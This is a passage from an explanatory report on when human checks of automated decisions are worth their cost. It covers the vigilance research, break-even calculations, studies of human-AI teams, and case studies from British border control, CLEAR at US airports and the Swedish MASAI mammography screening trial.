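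Detection improved even among students who got no feedback on the test cases. But feedback made sure students knew which targets they had missed, and Becker and colleagues recommend it. Their recommendation is compatible with the finding by Caruso and colleagues that feedback after every case makes the prevalence effect worse, because feedback limited to test cases draws attention to targets. Employers could also overdo feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe a simulated mammography task in which exaggerated reports of misses made people too ready to say "target".

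Seeing more targets seems to help with monitoring as well as review. Judith Gelernter, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had people watch simulated surveillance video for two hours. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* reports that people missed about 45% of threats when there were two, and 25% when there were 25. According to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), the 108 participants spent most of their time counting and sorting hats, and most of the threats they missed were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. The study varied how often the same kind of threat appeared, so it does not show that staged knife attacks would help a guard notice a different kind of threat.

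Becker and colleagues list several other ideas that have failed to remove the prevalence effect in the laboratory: showing people which parts of a picture they haven't looked at, filming them while they search, presenting half the picture at a time and making them wait before they answer. A simple change of instructions greatly reduced the effect. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, 125 adults had to pick the item most like a target in every picture, whether or not a target was there. At a checkpoint, however, screeners following this instruction would pick out a suspect object in every bag. When other researchers added a second step, asking whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned.

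### Practising failures and manual work

Deliberately exposing operators to failures during training should make them expect more failures on the job, and so check the system more. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with 24 people who used a decision aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. Participants who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training looked up more of the information they needed to verify its advice. The training significantly reduced complacency but did not eliminate it, and it did not prevent every wrong decision to follow the aid.

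The caution operators learn from seeing failures in training wears off, because each correct answer from the system makes another failure seem less likely. In the later spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, an early failure made little difference after 20 correct diagnoses. An employer whose system fails once in 10,000 cases would have to repeat the training regularly. The training failures would also have to resemble the ones operators need to catch, because catching wrong diagnoses does not give trainees practice at noticing that an alarm has failed to sound.

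Explaining the problem to people has a similar limit. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues taught some participants in a simulated flight task about automation bias and the errors it causes. These participants were less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the automation, which at least gave them something to question, but no less likely to overlook an event that the automation failed to report.

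Handing the task back to the operator from time to time could help with silent failures, because it makes the operator look at the gauges again. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested this with the flight simulation from the complacency experiments, in which an automatic routine handled the engine gauges. Midway through, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In a second group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly did so. A third group left the gauges to the routine throughout. All the groups detected few failures at first, but the first two detected significantly more after the manual period. The experiment lasted only 90 minutes, so it can't show whether the benefit would last a full shift.

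Switching between automation and manual control might itself disrupt people's work. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, found no lasting harm when 24 young adults alternated between ten minutes of automation and longer periods of manual control. This is only mildly reassuring, because each group had six people and nobody used the automation long enough to lose any skill.

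Ten minutes of manual work in every 90 also means doing without the automation 11% of the time. This does little harm if a person can do the job nearly as well as the machine. At a passport gate it could let more impostors through, given how often the passport officers in White's study accepted false photographs. Employers can avoid this risk by having people practice on a simulator or recorded cases, but then they pay for time that produces no useful work.

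### Forming an opinion before the machine answers

People who see a computer's verdict first tend to repeat its mistakes. If they commit to an answer beforehand, they ought to have an independent opinion to defend. *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), an honours thesis at the University of Adelaide, tested this with pairs of faces. One group of 74 people judged each pair, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system that was right 95% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The thesis compared them with 74 people from another study who saw the verdict straight away.

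Judging first did not improve the final answers. When the system was wrong, people who had judged first were right 64.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for those who had not. The thesis did not test whether this difference was more than chance. People changed their first answer in about 10% of cases, nearly always to agree with the system. In a second experiment with 56 students, even those who had called their first answer definite moved towards the system's answer in 43% of the cases where the system was wrong, though sometimes they only became less sure.

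A person's first answer, given before seeing the machine's, may be independent, but it helps only if somebody uses it. An organisation could record it and send every disagreement with the machine to another examiner. In the second experiment, the students' first answers were right 84.5% of the time and the system's 92.3%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about one pair in five, and the system would be right in about 70% of these disagreements. The other examiner would have many cases to review, and somebody would still have to judge every case before seeing the machine's answer.

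Showing the machine's confidence takes less labour, because people can concentrate on the cases where confidence is low, but the results are mixed. Carragher and Hancock's participants did slightly better when they saw a similarity score as well as a verdict, Mueller's participants did not, and the students in Zhou's X-ray study did worse with graded alarms when the system was highly reliable. Grading also cannot help with mistakes that the machine makes with high confidence, and it may do harm by leading people to give those cases the least attention.

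### Choosing better observers

Bursts of targets may change only the decision criterion, in which case people miss fewer targets but raise more false alarms. Higher sensitivity (d′) can reduce both errors. In the earlier example, where a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm, an observer with a d′ of 2 missed 56 of the 100 targets in 10,000 cases and raised 158 false alarms. An observer with a d′ of 2.5 would miss 37 and raise about 150. To miss only 37, the first observer would have to raise about 470 false alarms.

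Employers might find such people with a short test. *XRIndex* describes one for people with no experience of security work. Scores were related to how well people could tell threats from harmless images, rather than to how readily they reported a threat. The test could be useful for events such as the London 2012 Olympics, when employers had to recruit many untrained people. However, half the images in the study contained a threat. The same people would plausibly do best when threats are rare, but the study did not test this.

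Records from the job avoid this weakness. In the field studies of baggage screening, performance varied far more between screeners than with time on task, and Buser and colleagues showed that TIP scores predict the results of covert tests. However, it is difficult to collect enough cases to judge a person fairly. About 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That is reliable enough for comparing groups.

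Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. On average, reaching that level took 214 fictional threats per screener in half a year. In the last half-year of the study it took 324, because most screeners scored so well that it was hard to tell them apart. In that period 82% of screeners saw fewer than 324, so an airport that ranked them by score would have rewarded or punished some of them for luck.

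### Why two people are not twice as good

Adding a second reviewer can reduce misses. If each reviewer finds 70% of targets and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of targets. The pair will therefore find 91%, provided that either reviewer can stop a case. The table shows how this figure changes when the misses are related or when each reviewer relies on the other.

| Situation | Each reviewer finds | The pair finds |
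|---|---|---|
| Misses are unrelated | 70% | 91% |
| Half the targets are easy (95% found) and half are hard (45% found) | 70% | 85% |
| Both reviewers miss the same targets | 70% | 70% |
| Misses are unrelated, but each looks less carefully because of the other | 45% | 70% |

Two people searching the same pictures are likely to miss some of the same targets, because some targets are hard for everybody. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, distinguish misses caused by bad luck from those caused by the picture or the target itself. A searcher who misses a target because of the picture or the target would probably miss it again in the same picture, and a colleague with similar eyes and training might well miss it too. Chen and Howe report that in Wolfe's 2007 research, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to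 miss it as well, and a pair missed no fewer targets than its better member did alone.

The last row of the table shows the effect of relying on each other. A reviewer who knows that a colleague will look at the same case has less reason to look hard, and the colleague can reason the same way. If a person working alone finds a share h of targets, the pair does worse than that one person as soon as each member's rate falls below

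1 − √(1 − h).

If one person working alone catches 70% of failures, two people checking independently will catch more only if each catches over about 45%. A pair can therefore still do better than one person when both are slightly less careful than usual, but may do worse if each leaves the job to the other.

When two people supervise an automated system, both can rely on it as well as on each other. In the 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews of students were just as likely as individuals to overlook events that the automation did not report, and just as likely to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. Two people who follow the same wrong advice make the same mistake, even if they would have disagreed without it. A second person helps most when neither has seen the machine's answer or the other's.

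Other evidence favours having people work in pairs. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a simulated mammogram task by Kunar and colleagues, in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than people working alone. How much a second person helps depends largely on how similar the two people's mistakes are, which probably varies from task to task.

The rule for settling disagreements also matters. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of normal cases, their false alarms are unrelated, and either can stop a case, they will stop almost 10% of normal cases between them. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. With three equally good readers whose mistakes are unrelated, this would cut false alarms from 5% for a single reader to 0.7%, but would find only 78% of targets, compared with 91% when either of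 two readers can stop a case. Requiring both people to agree, as a European legal rule does for some biometric identifications, reduces false alarms further but makes misses more likely.

Chen and Howe tested whether the second reader's time would be better spent on test cases. They kept the number of images each person viewed about the same. In one arrangement, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and searchers used the time saved to view extra images that always contained a target, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. Second reviewers then examined the areas the first person had marked. The extra targets increased both hits and false alarms, without a clear gain in sensitivity. In the first of two experiments, people also took an average of 23 seconds to decide that nothing was there, compared with 13.5 seconds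 under the two-reader arrangement, so viewing the same number of images took more work. The study had only 14 initial searchers per experiment, none of them radiologists, but Chen and Howe considered the results too weak to justify a clinical trial.

Two people can also divide the kinds of target between them. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites work by Menneer and colleagues in which this division significantly reduced misses of rare targets, compared with having one person look for every kind. At an X-ray machine, one screener might look for knives and another for explosives. Each would have a simpler task and could not rely on the other to do it. However, both would have to inspect every bag, and neither would be looking for threats other than knives and explosives.

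## How can one tell whether a human check is worth its cost?

First and second reviewers, test cases and training all cost money. When a machine is almost always right, its owner will eventually ask whether to keep paying someone to check its decisions. The calculation is simple, but few organisations collect the figures it requires.

### The break-even loss

Consider a reviewer who looks at the cases a machine has passed and can stop any of them. Let p be the prevalence of targets, m the share of targets that the machine misses, and h the share of those missed targets that the reviewer misses too. The chance that a review catches a target the machine let through is then p × m × (1 − h). If a missed target causes an average loss of C and each review costs r, reviewing pays for itself when

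p × m × (1 − h) × C > r.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one case in 100,000 is a target, the machine misses 1% of targets and each review costs £0.10. Ten million cases then contain 100 targets, the machine misses one of them, and reviewing every case costs £1 million. If h is 30%, reviewers have a 70% chance of catching the missed target, so the review is worth its cost only if a miss costs more than about £1.4 million. If h is 90%, that threshold is £10 million. If the machine misses only 0.1% of targets, the two thresholds rise to about £14 million and £100 million.

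Security economists use the same kind of calculation. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, Stewart and Mueller (2011) estimated the benefit of airport body scanners by multiplying the chance of a successful attack, the loss it would cause and the share of the risk the scanners remove. They put the loss at $2 billion to $50 billion and the reduction in risk at 5–10%. The scanners were due to cost $1.2 billion a year. With average figures, the scanners would pay for themselves only if more than one attack from a US airport would otherwise succeed every two years.

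Stewart and Mueller solved for the attack rate because nobody knows it. Terrorists adapt to security measures, so past attacks are a poor guide. An airport could calculate a break-even rate for a human check on bags in the same way. Suppose a review costs ten cents, a missed bomb costs $2 billion, and m is still 1%. Review then breaks even when one bag in 140 million contains a bomb if h is 30%, or one in 20 million if h is 90%. The airport still has to judge whether bombs are more common than that, but this is easier than estimating exactly how common they are.

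C should be the average loss from a miss, which may be far below the worst case. Stewart and Mueller point out that many smuggled bombs would fail to go off and that aircraft can survive some explosions. The cost r has to include handling the reviewer's false alarms. If reviewers wrongly stop 1% of normal cases and each mistake costs £5 to sort out, r rises from £0.10 to £0.15, and the break-even loss at an h of 30% rises from £1.4 million to £2.1 million. Some false alarms also do harm that is harder to see. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, cite research showing that women wrongly recalled after breast screening suffer distress and may put off or skip their next appointment. However, r should include only money the organisation would save without the check. An officer who has to be on duty anyway in case the gates break down costs little extra as a reviewer.

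The formula also leaves out deterrence. Fear of being caught may keep impostors away even if the officer seldom catches anyone, so abolishing the post could raise p. A check that breaks even may still be a poor use of money if something else works better. In earlier work, Stewart and Mueller found that US air marshals, who cost over $1 billion a year, failed a cost-benefit test, while hardened cockpit doors passed it easily.

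### Measuring reviewers on the machine's own misses

Most tests of reviewers use ordinary cases, which give the wrong value for h if people and machines fail on the same targets, as may happen at passport gates. Researchers at City University in London had this problem with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. An earlier British trial had used 180 cases, but the software had missed only about 16 of the cancers in them, too few to measure how people did on its misses. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, therefore assembled 60 new cases. Thirty contained cancer, and the software had missed 20 of these. They kept the set otherwise similar to the earlier ones so that mammogram readers would not notice how often the software failed and become more careful.

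Twenty professional readers from the trial found only 52% of the cancers on average, and did especially badly on those the software had not marked. Those cancers might have been hard to see, so Alberdi and colleagues gave the same films to 19 comparable readers, who read them without the software. The second group found significantly more cancers, and the difference was largest for those the software had failed to mark. The missing marks probably explain part of the first group's poor result, but the researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, so differences between the readers may also have contributed.

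Wrong advice can have an even larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, much more often than a good system's would be.

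If a hospital estimated h from the inexperienced radiologists' ordinary results, it would get about 20%, which gives a break-even loss of about £1.3 million in the illustrative example. Their results with wrong suggestions imply an h of about 80%, which raises the break-even loss to £5 million. A wrong rating is not always a missed cancer, so the comparison shows only how large the hospital's error could be.

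How a machine presents its results also affects h. Patterson and Kunar asked 152 students to search mammograms for cancer, which was present in 10% of the images. A message correctly flagged two-thirds of the cancers. Some students saw no message on the unflagged images, while others saw one stating that cancer was absent or unlikely. Overall, students missed more cancers when every image had a message, and the gap in miss rates between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider. An employer that adds a green tick to every case the machine passes may therefore make its reviewers less useful.

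A trial that compares only average performance with and without a machine can hide the harm the machine does on cases it gets wrong, because its help on easy cases offsets that harm. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, warn that common assessment methods may miss such effects.

### The power to stop and the power to release

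Many reviewers can also release cases that the machine has stopped, as officers do at a passport referrals desk. Let w be the share of stopped targets that the reviewer wrongly releases. The share of all targets that get through is then

m × h + (1 − m) × w.

In the example, the machine alone misses 1% of targets. If h is 30% and w is 5%, the total with review is 0.3% + 4.95%, or 5.25%. Misses become more than five times as common, even though the reviewer catches most of what the machine missed and upholds 95 of every 100 correct stops. As with overruling a good decision aid, the reviewer has far more chances to do harm than good, here 99 correct stops to overturn for every miss to catch. This review cannot be justified as protection against misses, however large the loss from each one, because it increases their number.

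Review reduces misses only if

w < m × (1 − h) / (1 − m).

With these values of m and h, the reviewer may wrongly release at most 0.7% of the targets that the machine stopped. If the machine missed only 0.1%, the limit would be 0.07%. Error rates in the earlier experiments were far higher. White's passport officers accepted 14% of false photographs, and Huegli's screeners ignored 42% of true alarms for bombs in trays. Patterson and Kunar also saw signs of wrong overrides. In one of their four experiments, students missed more of the cancers that the message had correctly flagged than of those it had not, and the two researchers could not explain why.

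An organisation should therefore judge the power to stop separately from the power to release. The table extends the example to ten million travellers, 100 of them impostors. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the gates refuse 5% of honest travellers, as Frontex's target allows, and that officers wrongly suspect 1% of the honest travellers they see.

| What officers can do | Impostors who get through | Honest travellers stopped |
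|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 500,000 |
| Stop people whom the gates accepted | 0.3 | 595,000 |
| Release people whom the gates refused | 5.95 | 5,000 |
| Both | 5.25 | 100,000 |

The fewest impostors would get through if officers could stop people but never release them, but half a million honest travellers would then have no way past a machine's mistake, even if a glance at the passport showed that only the chip was broken. Letting officers release people would free 495,000 of these travellers and admit about five impostors, or one for every 100,000 honest people freed. If each impostor causes a loss of £10 million, releasing people is worthwhile as long as a wrongful refusal costs the traveller more than £100, before counting the officers' time. Somebody turned away at a border could easily lose more than that.

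For a bomb that would cause a loss of £2 billion, the same ratio gives £20,000 for each wrongly stopped case. Opening a suitcase costs far less, so it makes sense for an airport to search every marked bag, but not for a border agency to refuse every traveller whom a gate rejects. Border agencies can also make it safer to let rejected travellers through by requiring better evidence than an officer's visual check, such as fingerprints or a second officer's independent agreement.

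### Savings show at once and losses do not

An organisation that drops a human check sees the saving in its next budget, but the losses may take years to appear. In the illustrative example, ending the review of accepted cases saves £1 million per ten million cases and raises the expected number of misses from 0.3 to 1. There is still a 37% chance that the next ten million cases will contain no misses, and managers could easily take that as proof that the reviewers had been unnecessary.

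A clean record proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which this chance drops to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, that bound is about

3/n.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. They credit it to Hanley, and it works for more than about 30 cases. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can conclude only that the risk of death is probably below 1%.

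The machine in the example lets a target through once in ten million cases. Showing that a failure rate is below that level takes 30 million cases without a failure. At the rate Accenture reported for five British terminals, collecting them would take almost four and a half years. A machine that only just met the standard would have only a 5% chance of passing, because it would fail three times on average in 30 million cases. Even a machine ten times better would fail the test about a quarter of the time. Any change to the software, or to the methods that impostors use, weakens the case for counting the earlier results.

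The rule also assumes that somebody knows how every case turned out. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a report with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. Patterson and Kunar note that a radiologist learns of a missed cancer only if the woman develops symptoms before her next screening. An impostor who gets through a gate may never be discovered. If only a share d of misses is ever discovered, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(n × d). For example, if one miss in ten is discovered, the upper bound after 30 million cases with no known misses is one in a million, rather than one in ten million.

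Drug regulators face the same difficulty with side effects that doctors may or may not report. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators advise companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. For some side effects that did not occur in trials, they recommend the 3/n rule instead, which can overstate the risk because it gives an upper bound. Similarly, a new machine may be excellent even if its record is still too short to show it.

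Planted test cases avoid much of the problem, because the tester knows the right answer and doesn't have to wait for a real target. If a machine stops all of 300 realistic test impostors, m is probably below 1%. Measuring h is harder, since only the machine's misses count. At a miss rate of 1%, it would take about 10,000 test impostors to produce 100 misses, and even then an h of 30% would be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Testers would need fewer test cases if they did as Alberdi and colleagues did and collected cases that the machine is already known to get wrong. They would have to keep these cases rare within the normal work, because frequent targets would weaken the prevalence effect and make the measured h too low.

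Wrong releases are much easier to measure, because the machine stops nearly every test target. If reviewers handle about 430 stopped targets without a wrong release, w is probably below the 0.7% limit in the example. An organisation that can run only one test of its reviewers should probably measure wrong releases.

### What experiments with people and AI have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people, AI and the two together on the same task. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

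The average combines opposite effects, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people using an AI to classify birds were right 90% of the time, compared with 81% for people alone and 73% for the AI. With fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 55% of the time, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust the machine. The face-matching teams that did worse than the machine alone fit this pattern.

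These results count against having a less accurate person routinely review a machine that rarely fails. They don't settle the question, because many of the experiments scored overall accuracy, which treats every error alike. In the passport example, officers who can only release people raise accuracy from 95% to 99.95%, while officers who can only stop people lower it to 94%. By accuracy, the first arrangement is the best of the four and the second is the worst, although the first lets through about twenty times as many impostors. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that it may still be right to keep people in the process if they reduce rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average, and suggest measures that weigh errors by their expected harm.

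The experiments may also understate what people could learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that most studies had not given participants features that help them learn, such as feedback on how their decisions turned out. Combined human–AI results were somewhat better in studies with feedback, but the evidence was tentative. People who review a reliable machine's work are unlikely to get this benefit on the job, because they rarely find out when they have missed an error.

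*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which might reflect newer AI, but a later and much larger synthesis again found a loss. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most studies never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. AI agents also searched for and selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

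Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. However, only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, too few for a firm result, and the 2026 finding is a correlation that could reflect other features of those studies. In most of the decision tasks in the 2024 analysis, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person usually had the final word. A reviewer who can both stop and release works in the same way.

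## What happened where human checks were reduced?

Organisations that reduced human checks have differed greatly in how carefully they measured the effect. Britain's border agency relaxed some passport checks in 2011 and could not say afterwards how this had affected security. A Swedish trial removed the second reader from most breast scans and counted the cancers that appeared after a clear result. At American airports, a private company took over part of the identity check, and the government intervened after a man with a false identity got through. Europe's aviation regulator has so far declined to let a pilot fly an airliner alone during the cruise, because nobody has shown that this is as safe as having two pilots.

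### Shorter queues at the British border

*An investigation into border security checks* (Vine, 2012) gives the fullest account of the British case. John Vine was then the independent inspector of the UK Border Agency, which ran passport control. Its officers checked travellers against the Warnings Index, a database of people of interest to the police and immigration authorities. They also read the chip in electronic passports to compare the stored photograph with the printed one. Many ports also used Secure ID, which compared the fingerprints of people who needed a visa with the prints they had given when they applied.

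The Home Secretary, Theresa May, let the agency run a trial from 29 July to 4 November 2011 in which officers could skip some of this work at busy times. They no longer had to read the chips in passports from the European Economic Area (EEA), or look up EEA children who were travelling with their family or school. The ports that Vine inspected used these measures 2,081 times. Separately, managers suspended the fingerprint check 482 times between June 2010 and November 2011, nearly always at Heathrow. More than 100 of these suspensions came after May had ruled them out.

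The aim was to shorten queues while the agency cut about 600 jobs. Queues are the recorded reason for 234 of the 463 fingerprint suspensions in Heathrow's logs, and a lack of staff is the reason for 75. Only 44 entries mention health and safety, and 109 have no recorded reason. When the agency asked ministers to approve the trial, it did not clearly estimate how much the measures would shorten waits.

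The agency chose eight measures to judge the trial, including the numbers of forgeries detected and passengers refused entry. Its weekly reports left out refusals and focused on seizures of drugs and other goods, some of which had little to do with the trial, such as cocaine that a dock worker had found on a coal ship. The agency told ministers that it had identified no disadvantages, but its own figures for Heathrow were less reassuring.

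| Heathrow, August to October | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries detected | 96 | 106 |
| Passengers held for further examination | 3,843 | 3,046 |
| Passengers refused entry | 2,038 | 1,610 |

Examinations and refusals both fell by 21%, although the agency had told ministers that Heathrow's passenger traffic was up by 9%. The agency hoped that relaxed checks would free officers to concentrate on riskier travellers. If that had worked, officers should have refused a larger share of the people they examined. The share stayed at 53%, so officers seem to have examined fewer people without choosing them any better. The rise in forgeries detected is small enough to be chance.

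These figures don't prove that the trial let in people whom officers should have refused. Fewer such people may have arrived in 2011, and Heathrow had 8% fewer border staff. The comparison with 2010 is also flawed because Heathrow was already suspending fingerprint checks then. Ports recorded when they used the trial measures, so the agency could have compared refusals during those hours with refusals at similar hours under full checks, but it did not. Vine concluded that it was "not possible to quantify the extent of the risk".

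The head of the Border Force, the part of the agency that staffed the ports, thought suspending fingerprint checks carried an extremely low risk. He counted 156 suspensions at Heathrow in a year and put them at less than 1.8% of the checking effort. That figure may understate the risk, because Heathrow suspended the check mainly at its busiest times, when, according to some officers, high-risk flights were often arriving. His better argument was that the check had caught few people, about seven by June 2010 as he recalled, although later work found more. The agency never weighed these catches against the harm from the queues, as a break-even calculation would require, or estimated how many impostors the check deterred.

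The relaxation also spread further than ministers had agreed. Some officers at Heathrow and Gatwick believed that the trial included suspending fingerprint checks, partly because a plan for a strike that June had included it. Heathrow managers told officers not to question visa holders unless something raised concern, and warned that ignoring the guidance could harm their appraisals. One officer ignored the trial's instructions and questioned a man who had a valid visa and seemed genuine. His answers raised doubts, and he turned out to have swallowed 93 packages of cocaine. This case shows that questioning can uncover smuggling, but not how many others got through.

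### What it took to restore the checks

On 3 November 2011, the day after Vine raised his concerns, the agency's chief executive ended the trial and ordered full checks on everyone. In *Home Secretary's statement on border security*, May (2012) told Parliament that the head of the Border Force had also been suspended. The National Audit Office's *The Border Force* (2013) reports that only 1,869 passengers missed a full check in 2012–13, about one in 54,000.

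Queues were harder to control. In April 2012, only 81% of passengers from outside the EEA got through Heathrow's passport control within 45 minutes, against a target of 95%. The Border Force had cut its staff by 6% over the previous two years, partly because it planned to make more selective checks. It had to recruit earlier than planned and borrow staff from elsewhere. By March 2013, the share had reached 99.9%.

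Full passport checks also took officers away from other work. At Calais, the Border Force moved officers from searching lorries for hidden migrants to the passport queue three times between 6 and 8 April 2013. It suspended its own freight searches another 19 times in those three days for lack of staff, although the French port authority and contractors continued theirs.

In the first half of 2012–13, the Border Force missed its targets for refusing entry and detecting forged documents, even though it was checking almost everyone. Officials at two ports said pressure from queues sometimes left them less time to question people they suspected. Officers can check everybody and still examine each person less thoroughly, so the number of completed checks is a poor measure of security.

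### Lanes without gates

Automated gates offered another way to shorten queues. In 2013 the Border Force had 63 gates, but only 31% of eligible passengers used them, against a target of 50%. By 2023 it had more than four times as many gates. The next step may be to remove them. *Border biometrics move toward better gates, or none at all* (Burt, 2026) reports that US Customs and Border Protection, UK airports and others are expanding face recognition.

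A gate stays shut until the system reaches a decision, so a traveller whom it cannot identify has to wait. In a lane that travellers cross without stopping, that person keeps walking, and somebody has to pick them out of a moving crowd. In a hypothetical lane used by 20 people a minute, if the system refused 5% of honest travellers, as Frontex's target allows, officers would have to stop about one honest person every minute. If each case took three minutes, three officers would be busy all the time.

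The agency could reduce this work by making the system accept people more readily, but it would then also accept more impostors. A supplier's claim about how many travellers a lane can handle would therefore reflect only the saving in work. To assess security, an agency would also need to know how many test impostors the system accepted, and how many of the impostors it flagged still got past the officers.

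### Identity checks by a private company

CLEAR is an American company that gets its members through airport security faster. According to TravelPulse's *Security Breach Could Slow Down Passengers Traveling With CLEAR*, members paid $189 a year. They confirmed their identity with their eyes or fingerprints at a kiosk, and staff then escorted them to the front of the security line. This largely replaced having government officers from the TSA check their identity documents.

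In July 2022, a man got through CLEAR's lane at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, before the TSA found he was carrying ammunition. He turned out to be travelling under a false identity, according to CBS News' *TSA probes Clear after it let through a passenger carrying ammo*, which cites Bloomberg. CLEAR's spokeswoman blamed human error and said the company had dealt with the incident immediately.

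The case drew attention to how CLEAR enrolled its members. When face recognition software flagged a new customer, staff could verify the person's identity themselves and enrol them anyway. *We Finally Know Why The TSA Is Cracking Down On CLEAR*, on the travel blog View from the Wing, quotes a Bloomberg report that almost 49,000 customers had joined this way. *TSA Raises Major CLEAR Security Concerns*, on the blog One Mile at a Time, attributes the figure to the TSA's investigation. Some of the enrolment photographs showed only a chin and forehead, or a face behind a surgical mask.

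Staff enrolled the 49,000 people despite a flag, and most of them may well have been honest. Software cannot reliably match a picture of a forehead, so it would have flagged many genuine customers. CLEAR allowed its staff to override flags, and the published accounts do not show how often they did so wrongly. If an impostor enrolled under somebody else's name, the kiosk would correctly recognise his eyes or fingerprints on every later visit and confirm the false identity.

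In two other incidents, in January and March, people who had not enrolled in CLEAR got through its lane without an identity check, according to Travel Market Report's *Details Emerge of Other Airport Incidents that Forced Changes to CLEAR*, which cites Politico. One had taken a boarding pass from the rubbish, and the other had a pass for a different airport. Neither reportedly boarded a flight. More accurate matching would not have stopped them, because nobody ran a match on either person.

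The TSA responded by requiring a further identity check for CLEAR members. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the agency called accurate identity verification "foundational to aviation security", but declined to give details of the 2022 breach. View from the Wing objects that the checkpoint worked, since the ammunition was found, and that nothing suggests the man meant any harm. This is a fair point about the harm done in this case, but a scanner cannot recognise people the government has barred from flying, which is one reason to check identities.

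The TSA's response is also reasonable because the false identity was discovered only by chance. If the man had not been carrying ammunition, he might have boarded unnoticed, and CLEAR's record would have looked better. The true failure rate therefore can't be estimated from a handful of known incidents, and these accounts don't show whether CLEAR let through more impostors than TSA officers would have.

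### One reader instead of two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared this with having software first score each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

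*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. This means about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a 45% reduction. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives a similar reduction in workload, 44.2%. Radiologists also found more cancers with the software, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

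Finding more cancers does not by itself make screening safer. Some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding them can lead to needless treatment. The detection rate also leaves out the cancers that readers missed, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. NE Herald's *Fewer hidden tumors* notes that these are typically more aggressive. Some interval cancers develop after the scan, so no reader could have seen them. But because the trial assigned women to the two arrangements at random, such cancers should have been about equally common in both groups.

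*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) reports the final results of a trial that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

| Result | With AI, mostly one reader | Without AI, two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
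| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

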